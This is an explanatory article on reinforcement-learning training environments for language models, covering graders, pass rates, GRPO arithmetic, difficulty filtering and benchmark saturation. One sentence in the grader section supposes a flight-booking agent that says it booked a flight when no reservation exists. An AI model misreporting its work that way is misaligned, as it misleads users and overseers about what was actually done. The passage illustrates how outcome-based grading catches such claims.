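# Expert Knowledge and Lasting Difficulty in Training Environments for Language Models

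## What is a training environment, and what does it mean for a task to saturate?

A training environment is a setting in which a language model practises tasks. It consists of the files, tools or simulated software that the model can act on, and the results of its actions. A model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which gives it broad knowledge but little practice at completing tasks. Later in training, developers use these environments for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

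The first stage could draw on the whole internet. Kourabi and Patel (2026) point out in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that reinforcement learning has no comparable stock of ready-made tasks, so people or programs have to construct most of them. For the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people in early 2026, some at AI labs and some at the startups that supply them. Barber and Denain describe making tasks and environments as a key bottleneck, and warn that extra computing power is largely wasted on poor ones.

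### One training cycle

For example, a model may receive a written instruction to fix a bug in a software project so that the project's tests pass. It replies with an action, such as opening a file. The environment carries out the action and returns the result, here the file's contents, which the model uses to choose its next action. After perhaps dozens of steps, the model submits its work. A grader then runs the tests and scores the work, say 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fail.

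One complete try of this kind is an attempt (papers often say "rollout"). The software collects several attempts at the same task, eight or sixteen in many small experiments, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. It then compares their scores and changes the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, so that steps from the better attempts become more probable and steps from the worse ones less so. The cycle then repeats with another task. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, works this way and scores each attempt against the others at the same task. According to Kourabi and Patel, the Chinese company DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the code-hosting site GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

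The same loop fits very different activities. OpenEnv, an open-source toolkit for building environments, reduces it to a few commands that start an episode, submit an action and return the result, and report the current state. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) uses the word game Wordle as an example. The model submits a five-letter guess and learns which letters are correct, misplaced or absent. One attempt is a whole game of up to six guesses.

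### Environment, task and grader

A task is an instruction to reach some objective in an environment, together with the grader that scores the result. The grader may be a unit test (a short program that checks whether code behaves as intended), an answer key, or a second language model that checks the result against a list of criteria. The pass rate, written p, is the share of a model's attempts that the grader accepts. If the grader accepts two attempts out of eight, the estimate of p is 0.25. The pass rate depends on the model, and a stronger model may pass the same task every time.

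In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the environment is a code repository at a point in its history when some tests fail, plus the operating system and tools needed to work on it. The task is to repair the code, and the grader reruns the tests. Builders can collect such tasks from public code histories. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a project that began with 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub and ended with 21,336 tasks. The project kept a candidate only if at least one test failed before the known fix, every failing test passed after it, and the fix broke nothing that had worked before.

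Another of Barber and Denain's environments is a clone of a spreadsheet program. The instruction might ask for a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the model's table with a reference solution. One such clone can support hundreds of tasks. Coding environments more often hold just one task, because setting up a repository takes little work.

Graders also differ in what they check. Anthropic's guide to testing, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, separates the transcript, a record of everything the model did and wrote, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked the flight, but it has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database.

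Researchers use these terms more loosely than these definitions suggest. *Messier* (2026), a corpus of agent evaluations, defines a task as an instruction plus a starting state and treats the graders as separate items attached to it. In older work on reinforcement learning, the scoring rule is part of the environment. So "a thousand environments" may mean different things in two papers.

### Three uses of the same task

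A task with its grader has three uses. It can supply scored attempts for reinforcement learning, serve as an item in a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for measuring and comparing models), or yield worked examples for supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate a good solution step by step. Reinforcement learning is the main source of demand. An employee of one startup told Barber and Denain that requests for it outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps ten or twenty to one.

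Supervised training needs only one good attempt at a task, so it is practical when a good solution is easy to produce but a reliable grader is not, or when a model's attempts vary too little to compare. *WebAnything* (2026) describes a pipeline that builds simulated websites and turns a model's attempts at tasks on them into training examples. A checker inspects the final answer or the final state of the site, and the software cuts each accepted attempt into single steps for another model to imitate.

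Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used one environment in all three ways. In each task, a model has to diagnose why a computing job failed, and a program awards marks for each correct part of the answer. On 200 hard tasks, a small model (3 billion weights) averaged 0.309 out of 1. Supervised training on 1,200 worked examples raised its average to 0.828. Further training with reinforcement learning brought it to 0.830, a difference within the noise. Reinforcement learning without the worked examples reached only 0.325.

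These figures are weak evidence about the general worth of reinforcement learning. The run was short, the model was small, and the examples were perfect because the program that generated the tasks also generated the answers, which few professions have a program to do. Still, the experiment suggests that a task can be excellent material for one use and nearly useless for another.

### From checkable answers to professional work

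The current wave of reinforcement learning began with mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. OpenAI trained o1, released in 2024, on such problems, and DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. By early 2026, the people Barber and Denain spoke to expected the fastest growth in office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and building slides, while one thought mathematics might be shrinking. Engineers still build the software for these environments, but Kourabi and Patel report that finance professionals, doctors and lawyers now often design the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify how to score them. Scoring is difficult because no unit test can establish that a legal chronology or an investment memo is good, as Paper Instruments, the developer of one model for such work, argues in *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026). In the published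 research that the company surveys, coding has kept the largest share of the training mix.

### Two senses of saturation

A benchmark is saturated when it fails to separate the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approaching the highest score the benchmark appears to allow. If the scores cluster well below that level, they call the benchmark stagnant, since a better model may still score clearly higher. They concede that saturation and stagnation are often hard to distinguish in practice. A saturated benchmark still has some value. Anthropic recommends running tests that a model nearly always passes to check that later changes have not broken anything.

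For a training task, saturation concerns one task and one model. The task is saturated when all the model's attempts score alike at the top, so that p is 1. The weight update depends on differences between attempts, and here there are none. The same holds for a fixed environment as a whole: once a model has learned to solve all its tasks, it has nothing left to teach, as Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvHarness*, observe. (A task the model always fails is equally useless to it, for the same reason.)

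A task can be saturated as a benchmark but still useful for training, as with GSM8K, a 2021 collection of grade-school word problems. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists it among the older benchmarks in a passage about top scores that have moved close together. But Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, trained three small models on it and saw clear gains. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered versions of the problems, one model's score rose from 26% to 40% and another's from 9% to 20%. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the models scored higher than they had before training in 58 of 72 comparisons. Most of the progress came in the first 500 or so training steps, but the models' attempts kept earning different scores throughout.

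Results are similar on MATH, a harder collection with five levels of difficulty. Developers of the strongest models have largely stopped reporting scores on MATH-500, a sample from it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds no such score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, but cautions that a company may drop a benchmark for reasons other than saturation. Much of MATH is too hard for a small model. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights, which scored 36.6% after training on all five levels and 38.4% after training on only the easiest three. Training on the easiest three also gave a better score on the hardest level (14.9% against 12.5%), although that level was left out of the training. The researchers suggest that the model solved the hardest problems so rarely that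 including them added mostly noise. They expect the pattern to reverse for very large models.

A benchmark can also be far from saturated while a given model learns almost nothing from its tasks. Suppose a model always solves 70 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 30. Its score of 70% distinguishes it from a model at 60%, but its attempts at any given task all have the same result. Sagtani and Garg saw something close to this after their supervised stage. Their model still had room to improve on 160 of the 200 hard tasks, but on 95 of those its three test attempts earned identical scores. An average score is therefore a poor guide to whether a set of tasks is still worth training on.

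### Missing facts, long reasoning and a customs example

Niche expert knowledge means the facts, conventions and judgement that practitioners of a field hold and that are scarce in public text. A task that depends on it may be very short. A long mathematical proof is hard because the solver must get many steps right in a row, even though the question may contain everything the solver needs. One way to tell these two kinds of difficulty apart is to supply the suspected missing fact and see whether the pass rate rises sharply.

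The data company Turing made a comparison of this kind with Calendar Gym, an environment for scheduling meetings. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that agents (models that act through tools) succeeded about 90% of the time when the instruction gave each calendar's exact identifier, and about 40% when it described the calendars in ordinary words. The comparison is imperfect because an agent without the identifier must also take extra steps to find it. Most professional tasks also mix the two kinds of difficulty.

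In an invented example, an agent receives the papers for a shipment of twelve products and must assign each a ten-digit customs code, which determines the duty owed. The environment holds the invoice, the suppliers' descriptions, a searchable copy of the tariff with its legal notes, and a form for entering the codes. An experienced customs broker wrote the answer key. The grader compares the agent's codes with the key and accepts the attempt only if all twelve match.

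The invented example is close to real work. Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025) explain in *ATLAS* that the first six digits of a US tariff code follow an international standard and the last four are national. They built a dataset from 18,731 binding customs rulings, some of which depend on distinctions as fine as whether a semiconductor wafer is partly or fully fabricated.

One of the twelve products might be a spool of thin plastic filament made of polylactic acid. An agent that classifies it by material will choose the code for that polymer. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) use this product in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* to show why that is wrong. The notes to the plastics chapter put form before material, so the filament belongs under a different heading. The tariff and its notes are public and fill a few thousand pages at most. The paper attributes the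 difficulty to having to satisfy several competing rules at once, and much of a broker's expertise is knowing which rule takes precedence.

*HSCodeComp* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025), a real benchmark built from 632 products sold online, supports that view. Two specialists coded each product, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. The best agent in October 2025 got 46.8% of the ten-digit codes right, against 95.0% for experienced people. Giving agents the experts' written decision rules barely helped. One agent fell from 46.8% to 43.8%, another rose from 41.3% to 43.0%, and a third did not change. Those agents ran on GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, so the size of the gap is probably out of date.

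The specialists' key may contain mistakes. Zhang and colleagues examined 226 products where their system and the key disagreed on the first six digits, and they suspect that a fair number of the key's codes break the tariff's rules. They call these findings preliminary, and they had an interest in defending their own system. In the invented shipment, one wrong code in the broker's key would make the grader reject every fully correct attempt.

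## Why does a model learn nothing from tasks it always passes or always fails?

Under GRPO, a model's weights change only when its attempts at the same task get different scores. The arithmetic behind this also indicates how much the model can learn from tasks it passes only some of the time.

### The GRPO advantage

For each attempt, GRPO computes a number called the advantage. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, define it as:

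advantage = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

The group is the set of the model's attempts at one task in one training step, and its size is written as G in papers. The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. For each attempt, the training software works out which change to the weights would make that attempt more probable, then multiplies the change by the advantage. A positive advantage makes similar attempts more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

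Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task and one passes. The scores are a single 1 and seven 0s, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The pass gets an advantage of 0.875 ÷ 0.331, or about +2.65. Each failure gets −0.125 ÷ 0.331, or about −0.38.

| Passes out of 8 | Mean score | Standard deviation | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
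| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

With no passes or eight, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, and programmers add a tiny constant to it so that the division still works.)

Eight failures don't teach the model even what to avoid, because they don't show what would have worked better. This problem isn't limited to GRPO. Training is meant to raise p, the probability that the model passes the task, and each update follows the slope of p as the weights change. If p is exactly 0 or 1, it is already at its lowest or highest possible value, so the slope is zero.

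A model can still learn from tasks it always passes or always fails if the score covers more than correctness. Bae and colleagues, for example, also gave points for correct formatting and for keeping to one language. Eight wrong answers can then differ in total score, and the model learns about formatting. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so a small difference counts as much as a large one. If seven wrong answers earn full formatting points and the eighth loses a fifth of a point, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65.

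### Why the signal follows p(1 − p)

The size of the average update follows from the same formula. Leave out the division for a moment. A pass then has an advantage of 1 − p and a failure has −p. Passes make up a share p of all attempts, so together they push the weights towards passing behaviour with strength p × (1 − p). Failures make up a share 1 − p, and together they push the weights away from failing behaviour with strength (1 − p) × p. The average update is therefore:

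p(1 − p) × (average direction of passes − average direction of failures)

When every score is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so dividing by it changes the factor p(1 − p) to √(p(1 − p)). *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) gives the full proof. Both factors are largest at p = 0.5 and fall to zero at p = 0 and p = 1, but the square root falls more slowly. At p = 0.1, p(1 − p) is 36% of its peak and the square root is 60% of its peak. At p = 0.02, they are 8% and 28%. GRPO's division therefore gives rare successes more influence than they would otherwise have.

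The second part of the expression, the difference between passes and failures, varies from task to task, and p does not determine it. A rare success on a hard task may differ from the failures more instructively than a routine success on an easier task does. Mahrooghi and colleagues therefore use the square root only as an upper limit on the size of the update, and offer the analysis as a simplified intuition.

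### Groups that carry no signal

These formulas describe the average over many groups. In any one group, the model may pass or fail every attempt by chance, with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. The first term is the chance of all passes, and the second is the chance of all failures.

| Pass rate | No signal at G = 8 | No signal at G = 16 | No signal at G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
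| 2% or 98% | 85% | 72% | 27% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 30% or 70% | 6% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

When a model passes a task 2% of the time, all the attempts in a group of 16 fail 72% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them. With a group of 64, this happens only 27% of the time, but generating the attempts takes four times as much compute. A developer willing to pay for more attempts per task can therefore use harder tasks.

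*DRIFT* (2026) rearranges the formula to set a minimum pass rate for hard tasks. If a developer accepts a probability τ that a group of G attempts gives no learning signal, the minimum is 1 − τ^(1/G). For τ = 50%, that is about 8% with 8 attempts, 4% with 16 and 1% with 64.

### Experiments with filtering

Bae and colleagues tested whether leaving out tasks with little training signal produces a better model. They briefly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, on 1,107 worked solutions, then trained it with GRPO on mathematics problems. At each step, the model attempted 16 problems 16 times each. With balanced filtering, the software measured the model's current pass rate on each problem, discarded problems with rates outside a range centred on 0.5, and drew more until it had 16.

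The model averaged 20.2% on five mathematics benchmarks before GRPO and 26.3% after plain GRPO. With balanced filtering, the average ranged from 27.3%, when the filter removed only all-pass and all-fail groups, to 30.1%, when it kept only groups with pass rates from 0.3 to 0.7. For a model with 7 billion weights, the same 0.3 to 0.7 range raised the average from 39.6% to 41.8%. The paper's headline gain of 12 points is for one benchmark and is measured against the model before GRPO. The gain over plain GRPO on that benchmark was 4.8 points.

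Some results do not fit the arithmetic. Neither kind of group gives the model any information about correctness, so removing one kind alone should do little harm. But discarding only the all-fail groups lowered the small model's average to 24.9%, and discarding only the all-pass groups lowered it to 24.2%, while discarding both raised it to 27.3%. Chance may explain much of this, because one of the five benchmarks has just 30 problems, and a single answer there changes the overall average by 0.7 points.

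The paper's theoretical argument is also weaker than it looks. Training often includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. Bae and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the starting model is from the best possible model under that penalty. They state that this divergence is always at least p(1 − p) ÷ (2β²), which would make a pass rate of p = 0.5 the best choice. But the exact value is ln(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β. At p = 0.9 and β = 1, it is 0.035, below the supposed minimum of 0.045.

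The inequality is a second-order approximation, because the proof drops terms that are small only when β is large. A weaker penalty moves the peak, and at β = 0.1 the exact divergence is greatest at a pass rate of about 10%. So the argument holds at pass rates of 0% and 100%, where the divergence is zero, but it does not establish that the divergence always peaks at 50%.

This kind of filtering wastes computation, because the software must generate attempts before it can discard them. Training with Bae and colleagues' narrowest range, 0.4 to 0.6, overtook plain GRPO's best result in fewer than half as many updates, but it needed so many extra attempts that it could take longer overall. Mahrooghi and colleagues try to avoid this waste by predicting which problems will be informative. A second, small model reads each candidate problem and estimates √(p(1 − p)) from the text alone. The software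 usually picks the candidate with the highest estimate, sometimes picks one at random, and updates the predictor with the results.

They compared this method with plain GRPO on five models of 1 to 7 billion weights and two collections of mathematics problems, using the same hardware. On the larger collection, of more than 3 million problems, the method raised final accuracy by 2.7 to 4.3 points and reached plain GRPO's final accuracy in 28% to 64% fewer steps. One model trained four times from different random starts averaged 44.5% with the method and 40.3% without it, a difference far larger than the variation between runs. The largest saving in steps, 78%, came from the smaller collection. On that collection, where the same problems repeat more often, one of the five models did better with a rival method that records each problem's past results.

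Another rival method predicts p itself and picks problems near a target. It kept the average score in training closer to 0.5, yet it produced more groups without signal and did worse than plain GRPO on four of the five models on the larger collection. Here too, an average near 0.5 can include problems that the model always or never solves.

Both studies use only mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) filtered open-ended requests, for which a second model scored the answers against rubrics. They kept only the requests that the model they were training, which had 32 billion weights, passed 20% to 50% of the time at the start. On the hard prompts of the benchmark ArenaHard, the model scored 71.0 before any reinforcement learning, 76.5 after training with the filter, and 69.7 after training without it.

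Zhang and colleagues then compared three bands, using a different judge because the first was no longer available. Under the new judge, the starting model scored 68.6, the original band 71.2, a band of 10% to 30% 69.9, and a band of 40% to 60% 70.3. On a benchmark of Chinese legal work, the 40% to 60% band came first. They conclude that having a filter matters much more than its exact limits. That is probably right, since every band improved on the starting model, but the original band gained 2.6 points and the 10% to 30% band only half as much. The lowest band also left fewer than half as many training examples, which may account for its weaker result.

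### Is middling difficulty really best?

Tasks the model never solves were poor training material in other experiments too. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compares training on different subsets of mathematics problems for three models. Medium problems gave the best average score for each model, though they beat the full set by less than a point. Training on hard problems alone lowered scores by between 1 and 11 points. Yadav and colleagues, whose small model did better without the hardest problems, checked whether the shorter training run explained the improvement. Training on a random selection of the same size gave worse results than the full set, so the difficulty of the omitted problems seems to matter.

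Researchers disagree about how hard a task should be once the model can solve it occasionally. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) trained several models on one tenth of a dataset at a time. On GSM8K, training on the hardest tenth raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 39.4 points, compared with 24.3 for the middle tenth and 8.3 for the easiest.

This conflicts less with the other results than the title suggests. "Medium" here meant close to the middle of the dataset, and a capable model already solves the typical GSM8K problem most of the time. Attempts at the medium problems received different scores in only 19% of training steps, against 30% for the hard ones. Training on a random tenth of the problems also beat training on the medium tenth, with a gain of 34.9 points. All the problems were harder for a weaker model, and its gains ranged only from 36.5 to 40.3 points.

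The simple formula describes a single moment in training, but Pikus and colleagues also consider what happens as the model improves. A problem that starts at a 20% pass rate can move through the whole informative range, whereas one that starts at 80% soon leaves it. A fixed set of tasks should therefore start out harder than the formula alone would suggest.

Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, kept measuring difficulty while training a model with 1.5 billion weights on GSM8K. They found that moving to harder problems worked better than staying with problems of medium difficulty, but only up to a point. A model trained only on problems it solved in three to five of eight attempts reached 64.5% accuracy. A model that moved through progressively harder bands reached 65.9% by the time it was using problems solved in two to four attempts, but fell to 64.1% when it went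 on to problems solved in only one to three.

The order was the same in all three runs, but the differences are small. The staged version had also trained on easier bands first, so its advantage may come from the sequence rather than the harder band itself. Staying with medium problems did no better than plain GRPO, which scored 64.4%. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) likewise reports that easier problems help more early in training and harder ones help more once progress has levelled off.

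The best difficulty also depends on the training rule. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each score's difference from the group mean by that mean instead of by the standard deviation. If one attempt in eight passes, it gets an advantage of +7 and each failure gets −1, compared with +2.65 and −0.38 under GRPO. If seven in eight pass, each pass gets only +0.14 and the failure gets −1. The change shifts influence from easy tasks to hard ones. In training on about 50,000 mathematics problems, two models of 1.7 and 4 billion weights matched or beat the versions trained with GRPO on all four main benchmarks. A group with no passes still produces no update.

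Emphasizing hard tasks too much is risky. Some methods reward a model if at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k), which also emphasizes tasks it seldom solves. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that such training can reduce the model's chance of succeeding on a single attempt. The model uses the same weights for all tasks, so a change that helps with the hard ones can make it worse at others.

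### The rules practitioners use

The rules of thumb that Barber and Denain's interviewees use mostly fit this arithmetic. Several want a minimum pass rate of about 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% pass rate, a group of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing at least one success, while a group of 16 has only a 28% chance. A minimum this low therefore suits developers who can run large groups.

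One interviewee suggested dropping a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. The signal is still strong at that point, with √(p(1 − p)) at 92% of its maximum, so loss of signal cannot be the reason. A more likely reason is that the task has at most 30 points left to gain and will probably soon be too easy, while a task at 30% offers the same signal and more room to improve. Grader errors also make up a growing share of the remaining failures as true failures become rarer.

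The interviewees also want a spread of difficulties, for example some tasks with a pass rate of 0%, some at 5% and some at 30%, in the hope that the hardest become solvable after some training. A supply of harder tasks matters because tasks become easier as the model improves. In Li and colleagues' measurements, only 56 of the 270 problems that began in the medium band were still there at the end, and the model's average pass rate on the tracked problems rose from 66% to 80%. Unless a task's difficulty adjusts itself, developers have to keep measuring pass rates and replacing tasks.

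### What to do with tasks at 0%

Tasks that the model never solves are common. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found in *POPE* that a model with 4 billion weights failed all 32 attempts at more than half the problems in one popular mathematics collection. Discarding such problems saves computing power but also removes the tasks from which the model has the most to learn.

Partial credit can help if the work divides into parts. In the customs example, the grader accepts a shipment only if all twelve codes are right. The best agent on HSCodeComp in late 2025 got about 47% of individual codes right. At that rate, an agent would get all twelve right about once in 9,000 attempts, assuming its errors were independent. If the grader instead gave one point per correct code, nearly every group would contain different scores, and GRPO could use them with its formula unchanged.

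The drawback is that an agent can collect points on the easy products without ever learning the difficult one. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) found that neither scores for intermediate progress nor rewards for varied attempts got training started on a graph-search puzzle that the model never solved. They had to write their own versions of several of these methods, so the failures may partly reflect the implementation.

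Adding easier samples did work for Prakash and Buvanesh, whose model eventually solved the original puzzle. Qu and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics. They selected problems that their model had failed in all 128 attempts and mixed in others that it solved about 30% of the time. The model improved faster on the hard problems at first than when it trained on them alone, but then stalled at a lower level.

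A smaller experiment with two problems may explain the disagreement. An easy problem closely related to the hard one helped slightly, while an unrelated one slowed learning considerably. Easier samples of a graph puzzle presumably require much the same procedure as hard ones, which is less often true of two competition problems. So the practitioners' hope that tasks with a 0% pass rate will become solvable depends on whether the easier tasks teach skills that the harder ones need.

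Qu and colleagues' own remedy is to add the opening lines of a human-written solution to the problem as a hint, using the shortest opening with which the model succeeds at least once. The model then trains on equal numbers of problems with and without hints. Over 16 attempts without the hint, it solved 10% more of the hard training problems than it did with standard training. On recent competition problems, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 48% to as much as 58%, but that comparison is with the model before any of this training, so it does not isolate the effect of the hints.

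The benefit of hints carries over to problems without them partly because the model goes back over the hint while it works. When the researchers told it not to repeat or refer to the steps in the hint, it did better on problems with hints and worse on the same problems without them.

Another option is to train on worked examples, but the evidence for this is mixed. In Sagtani and Garg's experiment, worked examples accounted for almost all the improvement, while reinforcement learning alone barely helped. Qu and colleagues had poor results when they trained their model to imitate human solutions. With long training, the model memorised the solutions and then explored too little. With short training, it could not reliably write in either its own style or the human one. A plausible explanation for the different results is that Sagtani and Garg's examples showed exactly the kind of output the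 task required, whereas a written mathematical solution leaves out most of the trial and error a model needs to find it.

### When 0% means the task is impossible

None of these remedies is worth trying if the task has no reachable solution, but a low measured pass rate does not prove that it has none. A model with a true pass rate of 2% on a task will fail all of 128 attempts about 8% of the time. Qu and colleagues also warn that a tight length limit can make solvable problems look impossible, because the model runs out of space before it reaches an answer.

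Some tasks are impossible as written. In one example from Zhang and colleagues' QUBRIC work, a model rewrote a vague question about safe testosterone levels as a request for the exact limit in a named medical guideline. The model in training had no copy of the guideline, and all four of its sampled answers failed all six criteria. A second version of the question described an athlete's test results and asked for an assessment. Ten of its 13 criteria separated the better answers from the worse.

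For this reason, one founder told Barber and Denain that a task with a 0% pass rate is acceptable only if another annotator has solved it without seeing the answer. This check can also reveal an error in the answer key. If the customs broker's key had one wrong code, a second broker who coded the twelve products independently would probably disagree with the key on that product.

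## Why do benchmarks saturate, and which design choices delay it?

Benchmarks saturate because their items stay the same while models improve, which is also the basic reason training tasks saturate. Researchers rely on a benchmark to compare models over years, and replacing it means starting a new record of scores. The usual examples are GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests. The AI researcher Jason Wei recalls in *Successful language model evals* that it soon became hard to show big gains on them, and people stopped using them.

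Improving models will eventually saturate any fixed benchmark, but some benchmarks last much longer than others. To find out why, Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text benchmarks, most drawn from reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and origin, along with the scores of its top five models.

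### How the saturation index works

The study's main tool is an index from 0 to 1 that rises as the best models' scores move together. Write s₁ for the best score, s₅ for the fifth best and n for the number of items. The calculation starts with the uncertainty of each score, since a model that scores 90% on one set of items might score 88% or 92% on another. Textbooks give the variance of a score s as s(1 − s) ÷ n. Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n instead, so that a few benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of items don't dominate the results. They add the two variances, take the square root, and divide the gap between the scores by it:

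R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ √n]

index = e^(−R²)

Suppose a benchmark has 400 items, the best model scores 94% and the fifth best scores 90%. The square root of 400 is 20, so the variances are 0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 20 = 0.0028 and 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 20 = 0.0045. The uncertainty in the gap between the two scores is the square root of their sum, 0.0073, which is 0.086. The gap of 0.04 is 0.47 times this uncertainty, which gives an index of 0.80. If the fifth model had scored 70%, the gap would be 2.08 times its uncertainty and the index would be about 0.01.

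An index of 0.9 or more counts as very high saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 as high, 0.3 to 0.7 as moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 as low, and below 0.01 as very low.

| Benchmark | Items | Best score | Fifth-best score | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, scores close together | 400 | 94% | 90% | 0.80 (high) |
| Invented, scores far apart | 400 | 94% | 70% | 0.01 (low) |
| Invented, scores close together, more items | 10,000 | 94% | 90% | 0.34 (moderate) |
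| MATH-500 | 500 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 0.92 (very high) |

Dividing by √n makes the index more likely to classify a benchmark as saturated. With the textbook formula, a gap of 4 points on 400 items is 2.1 times its standard error, just enough to be statistically significant at the 95% level, and the index would be 0.01 instead of 0.80. When Akhtar and colleagues applied the textbook formula to their data, the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same band, though most of the others moved to a neighbouring one. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

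A more basic problem is that the index can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. The study's definition of saturation also requires the top models to be approaching the ceiling, but the study estimates the ceiling as the best score so far, so every benchmark meets that condition. LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%.

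The problem is worse for a very hard new benchmark. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom present 68 problems in the tradition of the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. They gave five AI models a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. The formula gives this benchmark an index of about 0.78, which is "high saturation", even though nearly all of its problems remain unsolved.

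The index is more informative when read together with the top score. Majumdar (2026) compared the two for four types of task in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*. The mathematics benchmarks with a high index all had nearly perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks also had a high index, but their top scores were well below the maximum. Majumdar attributes this to prompts that don't contain everything that determines a good answer. Some of the missing information is factual and could be supplied, such as a document or a client's preferences, but some is a matter of taste, which sets a limit that no model can get past. This is plausible for writing, but inconsistent judges or wrong answer keys could also hold scores down, and the comparison doesn't separate these causes.

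### What the 60 benchmarks have in common

Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. In a regression that included all the recorded properties, age and test-set size were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

Age alone has a modest effect. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend in the index is not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers keep tuning their models against the same items until the scores converge. If so, popular benchmarks should saturate faster than obscure ones of the same age, but citation counts had no significant association with saturation once the researchers controlled for age. Perhaps people simply wrote the older benchmarks for weaker models. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that they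 haven't identified the cause.

The finding about size partly follows from the formula. In the invented example, going from 400 items to 10,000 cuts the index from 0.80 to 0.34 without any change in the models. Still, larger tests do detect smaller differences, which matters most near the ceiling. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of a model's remaining errors as going from 80% to 81%. They estimate that detecting the smaller step takes about a hundred times as many items. The textbook formula gives a factor of about 12, because scores vary less near the ceiling, but even that would turn a test of 3,000 items into one of 36,000. When experts write the items, writing new, harder ones is likely to be cheaper than adding that many.

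Several popular safeguards made no detectable difference. One is keeping test items private so that they can't leak into training data. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation, but only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private. If privacy halved the risk of saturation from 50% to 25%, the expected number of saturated benchmarks among those four would fall from two to one, a difference that chance could easily hide. The evidence on answer format is better because the study included 28 benchmarks with a fixed set of answers and 31 with free-form answers. The two groups had similar levels of saturation. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones until the researchers accounted for their age, which was 16 months lower on average.

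Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing the items regularly, but their data give this little support. They cite Dynabench and BIG-Bench as projects that resist saturation, but neither is among the 60 benchmarks in their sample. The sample includes LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, which both add new questions over time, and their saturation indices are 0.99 and 0.77. New questions prevent a model from memorising the answers, but if the new questions are no harder than the old ones, the top models will still score about the same.

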